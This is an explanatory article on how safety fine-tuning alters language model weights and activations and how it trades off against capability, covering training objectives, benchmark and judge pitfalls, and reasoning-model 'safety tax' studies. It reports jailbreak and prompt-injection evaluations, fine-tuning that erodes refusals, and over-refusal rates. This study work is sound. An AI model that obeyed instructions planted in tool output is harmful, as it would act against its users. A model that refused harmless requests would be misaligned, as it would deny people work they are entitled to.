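# How safety fine-tuning changes a language model inside, and how it interacts with general capability

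## What safety fine-tuning is and which parts of a model it can change

Safety fine-tuning is training that teaches a language model to refuse or avoid harmful output. Developers apply it after the model has learned from a very large body of text. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its skill at algebra and its habit of refusing a request for a bomb design both depend on the same few billion numbers. How safety fine-tuning changes those numbers is an open research question. The changes affect how much capability (performance on tasks unrelated to safety, such as mathematics, coding or factual questions) the model loses, and how easily later training can undo the safety fine-tuning.

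Most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internals to study them. The findings may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The network processes trillions of tokens and adjusts its weights to predict each next token better. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given one quiz question may reply with another, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training data. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it.

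Instruction tuning doesn't limit which requests a model will serve, so the model will attempt any task that a user can phrase and it has the ability to do. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes safety fine-tuning as the stage that adds this limit.

Developers use three main methods for this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses to example requests. For harmful requests, these responses are usually refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network, the reward model, on people's comparisons of answers, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the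 rejected one.

RLHF and DPO have the same underlying objective. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in a frozen earlier copy, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which each answer's old probability gets multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. The extra term cancels when one compares two answers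 to the same request, which is why DPO needs no reward model. Write $s(y)$ for the part that remains, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for answer $y$. With a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both methods therefore discourage the model from drifting far from its starting point, but only as far as its answer probabilities go. Neither objective fixes which of the model's internal numbers move, or by how much. Plain SFT has no such penalty at all.

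In practice, pretraining, instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning mix rather than following a tidy order. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example outsiders can check because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a further 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a shorter stretch of training on long documents. Then come SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and roughly 47 of those days came before SFT.

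That list contains no separate safety stage; the safety examples are mixed into the general data. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million SFT examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 DPO pairs, according to the breakdown that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of instruction following, mathematics practice and safety training. What a comparison measures depends heavily on the reference checkpoint, the saved version of the model used as the "before".

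### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A running model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training determines the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular request. Safety fine-tuning affects activations only by changing the weights. The same weight change can alter the activations a lot for some requests and almost not at all for others.

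Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass it through several dozen layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list at each token position the residual stream. Layers do not replace its contents; they add to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, so that the state at the end of a request can draw on a word near the beginning. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information at each position separately. With normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

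$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A token's final state is the sum of its starting vector and everything that every head and MLP added to it. Because the state is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much one head contributed to a refusal.

These parts store their weights in matrices. An attention head has four. Two determine which earlier positions the head draws on, a third determines what it copies from them, and the fourth maps the result back into the residual stream. A standard MLP layer has two matrices. The first maps the stream to a larger set of values, called neurons. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron, and the second matrix maps the results back into the stream. Some newer models, including Llama 3, add a third MLP matrix that acts as a gate. Safety fine-tuning can change any of these matrices,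 as well as the tables that turn tokens into vectors and final states into token probabilities. Researchers use ΔW for the weight update, which is one of these matrices after training minus the same matrix before training.

### The linear algebra, with one example

A list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A residual stream has anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions. Many researchers work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The projection of an activation onto that direction, which is the length of the part that points along it, then measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

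Take a toy model whose activations have two entries, and suppose that safety training adds this update to one of its matrices:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activation $h = (2, 1)$ gives $\Delta W h = (3\cdot 2 + 4\cdot 1,\; 0) = (10, 0)$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into input directions, matching output directions, and a stretch factor for each pair, called the singular value. Here only one pair has a nonzero singular value. Its input direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, its output direction is $(1, 0)$, and its singular value is 5. The projection of $h$ onto the input direction is $0.6\cdot 2 + 0.8\cdot 1 = 2$, so the output has length $5 \times 2 = 10$ along $(1, 0)$.

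The matrix sends the rest of $h$, $(0.8, -0.6)$, to zero. This remainder lies in the null space, the set of all inputs that the matrix sends to zero, which here consists of every multiple of $(4, -3)$. The null space is a subspace, a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This update has one, so its rank is one.

Suppose that harmful requests produce activations near $(3, 4)$ and arithmetic problems produce activations near $(4, -3)$. The two activations are equally long, but the update shifts the layer's output by 25 for the harmful request and by 0 for the arithmetic problem. Safety training would then have changed the weights without affecting arithmetic. If arithmetic problems produced activations near $(2, 1)$ instead, the same update would shift their output by about 10. Much of the disagreement about safety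 and capability is about which of these cases real models resemble.

Real updates are messier than this one. If we replace the bottom row with $(-0.08, 0.06)$, the singular values become 5 and 0.1. The rank is now two, so every nonzero input changes the output, but $(4, -3)$ changes it by only 0.5. Researchers therefore pick a cut-off and treat singular values below it as zero, so claims about "low rank" or "the null space" depend partly on the cut-off they choose.

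### Two questions that people often confuse

People who describe a trade-off between safety and capability may mean either that safety training lowers capability or that training for capability lowers safety. These two claims are about different experiments.

To test whether safety training reduces a model's general capability, researchers check whether the model is worse at mathematics or coding after the training. Such a loss is usually called the alignment tax. According to Wiktionary, the term first appears in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who attributed the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) applied the term to language models by comparing a model's scores with and without an alignment method.

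Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, defines a performance tax as a drop in a model's score on some capability after alignment. He distinguishes this from the money and time spent on alignment, and he notes that the tax can be negative, since fine-tuning sometimes raises scores. Early uses of the term "alignment tax" covered more than safety. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to the effects of a procedure that aimed at helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness. The tax of safety fine-tuning alone is narrower, covering only the capability that a model loses relative to the same model just before that training.

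The other claim concerns the reverse order, in which safety training comes first. Researchers take a model that already refuses harmful requests, train it further on something innocent such as mathematics problems, and check whether it still refuses. This further training is called benign fine-tuning. It is common because companies adapt released models to their own data, and it can also happen within a single developer's pipeline. In Olmo 3, for example, training on checkable tasks comes after the SFT and DPO rounds that contain the safety examples.

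Whether safety fine-tuning lowers capability scores, whether its effects last, and whether it shares mechanisms with capabilities are separate questions. A refusal mechanism that shared nothing with arithmetic might leave arithmetic scores unchanged and still fade under later training, because nothing in the later data reinforces it. How fast it faded would also depend on how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to small weight changes, which researchers quantify with Fisher information. A model might also lose points on a chemistry test only because it now refuses harmless questions, a fault known as over-refusal. The model would be less useful, but the lower score would be poor evidence that safety and chemistry share mechanisms.

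### Three hypotheses

Safety may be a separate mechanism that acts only when a request looks harmful. Jain and colleagues argue for a version of this in which safety training makes a small change to the MLP weights that mainly affects unsafe inputs. The architecture allows this kind of separation. A single attention head often works in a subspace of just 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can add to completely different subspaces and never interact. If safety works like this, the update ΔW should barely affect activations from ordinary tasks, and undoing it should bring back harmful answers without changing test scores.

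The same analysis by Elhage and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt such a clean separation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by 100 to 1, and they all communicate through the same stream. Barez and colleagues discuss a related idea, superposition, in which a model encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, a weight change aimed at one feature would also affect others.

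Another, simpler argument that safety and capability share parts of the model is that a model must recognize that a request is about a bomb before it can refuse to give bomb instructions. The language processing this requires presumably also helps with chemistry homework. On this second hypothesis, safety and capability are entangled, so an edit that removes refusal should visibly damage other abilities too.

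The remaining hypothesis is that safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes only how the model uses it. Rafailov and colleagues describe the purpose of preference training similarly, as selecting desired behaviour from a model's broad knowledge and abilities. In their example, a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes but still write good code. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) traces a stronger form of the idea to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. That hypothesis holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that later stages mainly teach format and style.

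Laubrock distinguishes between representation, the information recoverable from a model's activations, and readout, the way the model turns that information into an answer. If safety training changes only the readout, then a simple classifier trained on the activations of a refusing model should still find the knowledge that the model declines to give. A small intervention might also get the model to give that knowledge. The change need not be in the last few layers, though, because the model can start turning a representation into an answer early in the network.

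Redirection could be true alongside either of the other two hypotheses, because it concerns what happens to harmful knowledge, while they concern which parts of the model produce refusals. A finding that harmful knowledge survives safety training would therefore support redirection, but it would not show whether refusal shares its parts with arithmetic. Separation is also a matter of degree, and it may differ between layers or between a model trained with SFT and one trained with DPO.

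## Measuring safety and capability from a model's outputs

The simplest way to find out what training did to a model is to give the same prompts to the versions from before and after training and compare their answers. This doesn't require access to weights or activations, but it involves several choices, each of which can change the result.

### The reference checkpoint and the capability goal

The measured effect of safety fine-tuning depends on which model the investigator picks as the "before" model, as the public intermediate versions of Olmo 3 show. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of hazardous prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The base model's unsafe rate was 39.0% on SORRY-Bench and 35.4% on AILuminate, and the finished Instruct model's rates were 3.9% and 9.8%, so training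 after the base model removed most of the unsafe answers. But the rates straight after SFT were 3.0% and 4.8%, which means the later DPO and reinforcement learning stages roughly doubled the unsafe rate on AILuminate. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the safety examples.

The next step is to choose a capability goal, a task with checkable answers that researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that safety results are close to arbitrary without one. They point to two highly cited methods for keeping a model safe during benign fine-tuning. The papers that introduced these methods differ in the layers trained, the training settings, the test questions and the judges, so their numbers can't be compared. Vishnubhotla and colleagues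 tune the settings for accuracy on the task, as a practitioner would, and then measure the safety of the resulting model.

The study fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion) using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank update ΔW. It tried two ranks and two choices of layers, and trained for five epochs (passes through the data). Four of the five datasets have checkable answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC (multiple-choice school science), Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning) and BoolQ (true-or-false reading questions). The fifth, Alpaca, is a general instruction set with no standard accuracy measure. To measure safety, the study collected 1,840 harmful prompts from existing benchmarks and reported the share of answers that Llama Guard 3, a classifier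 from Meta, flagged as harmful.

Accuracy rose in nearly every case, while harmfulness rose in some cases and fell in others. In the best GSM8K version of Llama-8B, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 68.5% and the share of harmful answers from 5.1% to 6.9%. On Science10k, the same model's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1%, and its share of harmful answers fell to 3.6%. Qwen-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the prompts before fine-tuning and to 8.5% after GSM8K. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell. The last epoch usually had the best accuracy, so a researcher who stopped after one epoch would report a bigger safety loss than users of the finished model would see.

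That recovery may not be general. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on general instruction data, and harmfulness either kept rising or stayed high through all five epochs. Both studies tested Llama-3.2-1B and got consistent results, since it was the only model in the later study whose harmfulness increased on average. Nobody has yet explained why the other models in that study recovered.

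### What to test, and how to plot it

A model that declined every request would get a perfect score on harmful prompts. Tests of harmful compliance therefore need to be paired with a test of over-refusal, which uses harmless requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 contrasting unsafe ones.

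In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) labelled answers from 21 open models as refusals, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They measured each model's over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts it refuses, and its harmful compliance rate, which is the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer. On the OR-Bench benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.3% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 0.3% and 29.7%. Both rates were low for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.8% and 0.2%) and high for Airavata, a small model from India (40.7% and 11.7%).

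Across all the models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two are effectively independent. That result depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the correlation across the other models in their results is about −0.38, which looks like a modest trade-off, though some twenty models are too few to distinguish it from chance. The safer reading is that a model can have low rates of both, as Qwen-2.5-7B does.

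Researchers measure capability separately, using tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects) or the task the model was fine-tuned for. They compare scores from before and after safety training to measure how much reasoning ability the model loses. Some studies use finer categories than safety and capability. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, sorts fifteen benchmarks, with 12,538 prompts in all, into harmful misuse, offensive cyber tasks, excessive refusal, and general knowledge and reasoning.

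The investigator can then plot each checkpoint with capability on one axis and harmful answers on the other, and report over-refusal beside it. The points that no other point beats on both axes form the Pareto frontier. The table gives some of these points from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who compared plain LoRA with SafeLoRA, a variant that adjusts the weight update after training to protect refusals.

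| Model and task | Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| | LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| | SafeLoRA, least harmful | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | Before fine-tuning | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| | LoRA, most accurate | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 75.9% | 9.7% |
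| | SafeLoRA, least harmful | 67.8% | 6.6% |

For Llama-8B, harmful answers can be cut by more than half with a loss of only 0.7 points of accuracy. Reducing them further, from 3.2% to 2.5%, lowers accuracy by another 18 points. A reader who saw only the safety scores would choose the version that had lost nearly everything it learned about mathematics. For Qwen-8B, plain LoRA is both safer and more accurate than either SafeLoRA version.

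### Answers that make no sense

The plot depends on accurate labels, but fine-tuned models sometimes produce answers that fit none of the labels. Every correct answer is a single letter in the ARC data and "True" or "False" in BoolQ, and models trained on these sets began to answer everything that way. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, the Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", which Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

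This was common enough to distort the totals. After ARC training, measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the most accurate LoRA version of Qwen-4B, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for that of Qwen-8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the outputs and found that many were incoherent. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a separate language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text, and found that measured harmfulness rose with it. They think the classifier was counting a loss of capability as a loss of safety.

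The measured attack success rate can depend heavily on how nonsense outputs are counted. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts, gives harmful answers to 10, refuses 70 and produces nonsense for the other 20. If nonsense counts as harmless, the attack success rate is 10/100, or 10%. If everything except a refusal counts as a success, it is 30/100, or 30%. If nonsense is excluded, it is 10/80, or 12.5%. Suppose also that the reference checkpoint gave 15 harmful answers and no nonsense. Training would then have cut the attack success rate by a third under the first rule and doubled it under the second.

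The rule for counting invalid outputs can change real results even more. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited several safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One of them, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return. Llama-3.1-8B produced valid output on only 116 of 300 items. Its attack success rate was 68% among valid outputs, 88% if invalid outputs counted as successful attacks, and 26% if they counted as safe. Under the last rule, it ranked as slightly safer than Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had almost no invalid outputs. More capable models tended to produce more valid output (a correlation of 0.55), so the counting rule also changes how closely safety appears to follow capability.

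One partial remedy is to filter answers for coherence before judging them. This matters most in experiments that alter a model's activations, which can easily make its output incoherent. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, scores only the answers that pass an automatic check and reports what share passed. An answer fails if, for example, it is shorter than 15 characters or loops on one word. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) needs a similar filter because its attack success rate counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. However, filters can also remove valid answers. A 15-character minimum removes "FALSE", but it would also remove a refusal as short as "No." And if a model breaks down mainly on the most dangerous prompts, filtering leaves an easier set of prompts. Reporting the share of incoherent answers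 next to the attack success rate lets readers redo the count under whichever rule they prefer.

### Judges, benchmarks and chance

Coherent answers are also hard to evaluate. Researchers use other language models as judges because people can't read millions of answers, but how far these judges can be trusted depends on what they are judging. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, to score the same answers. The correlation between the judges' scores was 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. On one benchmark, the harmful compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mostly on answers that gave partial or indirect help, or that opened with a warning and then complied.

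Judges disagree partly because they define "unsafe" differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, with a judge trained to detect whether the model did what the user asked. The second judge generally flagged more responses, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something harmless. For Llama-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. Rewriting the judge's instructions may not fix this. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the prompt defined safety differently from the definition they had learned.

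The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked judges against 6,642 human labels. People looked only at answers that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and they agreed about 1,437 of them, or 22%. The study proposes a correction:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \text{precision},$$

where precision is the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. At a precision of 22%, a reported attack success rate of 30% would shrink to 6.6%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

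These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary before-and-after tests. Four of the five prompting methods were adversarial, which can produce strange text. One judge had also already labelled every answer in the sample harmful, so the harmless ones were unusually deceptive. The sample excludes harmful answers that the first judge missed, and the correction doesn't account for them. Still, two findings apply to ordinary tests. Precision differed between models and between types of prompt, so subtracting the "before" score from the "after" score may not cancel a judge's errors. The judges were also sometimes wrong when they agreed almost unanimously, so a majority vote doesn't guarantee a correct label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges less reliable on financial advice than on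 overt harms such as violence.

Changing the prompts can reverse a conclusion even when the judge stays the same. After GSM8K training, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on prompts from BeaverTails. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studies adding a vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning. When the vector was strong enough, harmful compliance by two Qwen models approached zero on two standard benchmarks, but the models still complied with about 25% to 43% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

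Safety scores also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed. The largest difference was for Llama-1B, whose harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Even a single fine-tuned model gave different scores on repeated tests, because it samples its answers at random. A gap of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that a training method had an effect.

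### Whether safety scores only track capability

A model's safety score may rise because the model became safer or because it became better at taking tests. Ren and colleagues set out the standard version of this concern in 2024.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) standardised the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks. As each model's capability score, they used the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores along which the models differ most. It captured 71% of the variation. They then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between capability and each safety benchmark. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 82%, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had 81%. Making a model bigger would improve its scores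 on both, which a developer could then advertise as progress on safety.

Tests of refusal gave different results. On three sets of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), the correlations with capability ranged from −28% to −43%. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. So the safetywashing criticism does not apply to the tests that matter most for safety fine-tuning, at least for the models of 2024.

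In a July 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, into a capability score. How strongly safety scores correlated with capability depended on the metric, even within one benchmark. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each as safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while the share of safe records correctly labeled safe had a correlation of 0.16.

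R-Judge's headline metric has a stranger flaw. It is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the label "unsafe". A program that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share π of unsafe records, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Labeling every record unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with usable output scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

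A safety test also becomes uninformative when models refuse every request. Wang and colleagues also gave the models harmful requests wrapped in a published jailbreak, and 11 of 22 models refused all of them. Such a test can't rank those 11 models, and it can't show an effect of safety training on a model that refuses everything both before and after. Averaging over three jailbreaks left no model with a perfect score. It also raised the capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, from 0.50 to 0.72. The two tests should agree because both measure harmful compliance, but they provide little information about other kinds of safety.

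The correlation between jailbreak safety and capability depended on which models were in the sample. It was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 after Wang and colleagues expanded the set to 41. Within single developers it was 0.67 for Anthropic, 0.64 for OpenAI, 0.80 for Qwen, and −0.40 for each of Meta, Google and Mistral, with an average of 0.26. Each developer had only four to eight models, so the individual values mean little. Models with similar capability differed widely in jailbreak safety. Among the more capable ones, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is safest, so general capability does not by itself determine how often a model refuses.

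### Why comparing different models is not enough

Even if the safest models are also the best at mathematics, safety training may still harm mathematical ability, because a larger budget can pay for both a stronger model and more safety training. Suppose a well-funded developer has a model that scores 80 on a mathematics test. Heavy safety training lowers the score to 75 and leaves the model with 2% harmful answers. A developer with less money starts at 50, does a little safety training, and ends at 49 with 20% harmful answers. The safer of the finished models scores 26 points higher in mathematics, even though safety training lowered both models' scores.

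Al Hasan and Biswas find that refusal behavior stays fairly stable within a model family, such as Llama or Qwen, and suggest that post-training shapes this behavior more than architecture does. They may well be right, but their conclusion has the same problem. Models in a family tend to share pretraining data, design choices and a development team as well as a post-training recipe, and a comparison between families can't separate their effects.

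Ren and colleagues give an example of a metric that works for comparing calibration methods on one model but not for comparing calibration between models. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the actual outcomes. It combines calibration error, which is the part of interest, with a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. If a researcher tries two calibration methods on one model, accuracy may barely change, so the difference in Brier score mostly reflects calibration. Across different chat models, however, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so ranking models by it amounted to ranking them by accuracy. Calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

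To learn what safety training did to a model, researchers need to compare it with the same model without that training. Ideally, they train two copies of one checkpoint for equally long, one with the safety examples and one with harmless examples in their place, and repeat both runs with several seeds. A plain before-and-after comparison is weaker because any further training might change the scores. Fraser and colleagues built a similar control for benign fine-tuning. They had Llama-1B write its own answers to the questions in the training set, then fine-tuned it on those answers using the same procedure. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with answers written by people, so most of the damage in that experiment came from the human-written answers rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

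## Measuring what safety training costs in reasoning ability

Some of the largest losses in reasoning ability that researchers have attributed to safety training occur in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. To test for such losses, researchers usually take a finished reasoning model, add a round of safety training, and compare its scores in mathematics, science and coding before and after.

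Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the cost formally. Write $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ for the expected score on reasoning tasks of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ for the weights just before safety training. The change and the tax are then

$$\Delta_r = \mathcal{J}_r(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0), \qquad \mathcal{T}_r = \max(0, -\Delta_r).$$

The tax is the size of the drop in score, or zero if the score improves. Their own 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.50% on five tests before safety training and 64.82% after, a tax of 0.68 points. But on one of those tests, a set of 166 programming problems called LiveCodeBench, its score fell from 39.76% to 33.73%, a tax of 6.03 points. The average fell much less, partly because scores rose slightly on three of the other tests.

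Because the formula counts any gain as zero, noise can also look like a loss of reasoning ability. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that most of these studies use, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If the model solves one more problem after one training run and one fewer after another, the changes average to zero but the taxes average to 1.7 points, so it is safer to average the signed changes.

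### The "Safety Tax" experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave this loss of reasoning ability its name. They studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model trained first for reasoning and then for safety. They downloaded three finished reasoning models built from that chat model: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They did the safety training themselves, using SFT on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs and updating all the weights.

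The experiment compared two sets of safety data. In DirectRefusal, every harmful request gets a refusal, and the reasoning before it is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote long reasoning that differs from request to request. The harmful score is the share of answers to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that an automatic judge classifies as harmful.

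Reasoning training raised s1.1-32B's average accuracy on AIME, GPQA and MATH500 (500 competition problems) from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it also weakened refusal, raising the harmful score from 16.7% to 60.4%. Safety training then lowered both scores. DirectRefusal cut the harmful score to 0.8% and accuracy to 32.5%, a loss of 30.9 points that left the model less accurate than the chat model was before reasoning training. SafeChain cut the harmful score only to 30.8%, but accuracy fell just 7.1 points, to 56.3%.

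The table gives GPQA accuracy followed by the harmful score, both in percent, for all three models.

| Version | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.4 / 16.7 | 40.4 / 16.7 | 40.4 / 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 58.6 / 60.4 | 55.6 / 50.7 | 49.5 / 29.5 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 34.9 / 1.2 |
| Then SafeChain | 51.5 / 30.8 | 54.6 / 42.1 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

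Reasoning losses were not proportional to safety gains in these results. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by one point, or two questions, and made the model somewhat safer. It lowered LIMO's score by eight points and slightly raised its harmful score, so LIMO lost accuracy without becoming safer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but their experiment can't establish this because it has no control run on harmless examples. The safety data consisted entirely of harmful requests, and training for five epochs on such narrow data might itself damage a model. The SafeChain paper had reported improvements in some reasoning scores, but its full dataset also includes harmless requests. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), more cautiously concludes that the loss depends on how the model is trained and tested, and that researchers shouldn't assume it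 is inevitable.

### Whether short refusals shorten reasoning

DirectRefusal's one-sentence reasoning may explain the damage, since a model trained to stop reasoning early on harmful requests might also stop early on mathematics. This explanation fits the gap between 30.9 and 7.1 points, but the two datasets also differ in wording, variety and author.

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reasoning length more directly. They trained four reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safe responses to jailbreak prompts plus 100 harmless requests. The safe responses had long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, short reasoning from GPT-4o, or no reasoning.

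Short reasoning cut the average attack success rate from 52–63% to 1–13%. The four models' average scores across MATH500, AIME and LiveCodeBench changed by +1.3, −4.4, −3.0 and +1.8 points. In the model that lost 4.4 points, one version with long reasoning lost 5.3, so short reasoning can't be the main cause of that model's loss.

Empty reasoning was sometimes much worse. It didn't change the 7-billion-parameter model's average, but it lowered Qwen3-14B's by 13.2 points and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's by 19.1 points. The losses were uneven across benchmarks. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench and didn't change at all on AIME. The DeepSeek model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH500 and got slightly better on LiveCodeBench. A general loss of reasoning ability would probably have hurt both competition mathematics and programming in each model. It seems likelier that each model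 learned to skip its reasoning on certain kinds of prompts, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

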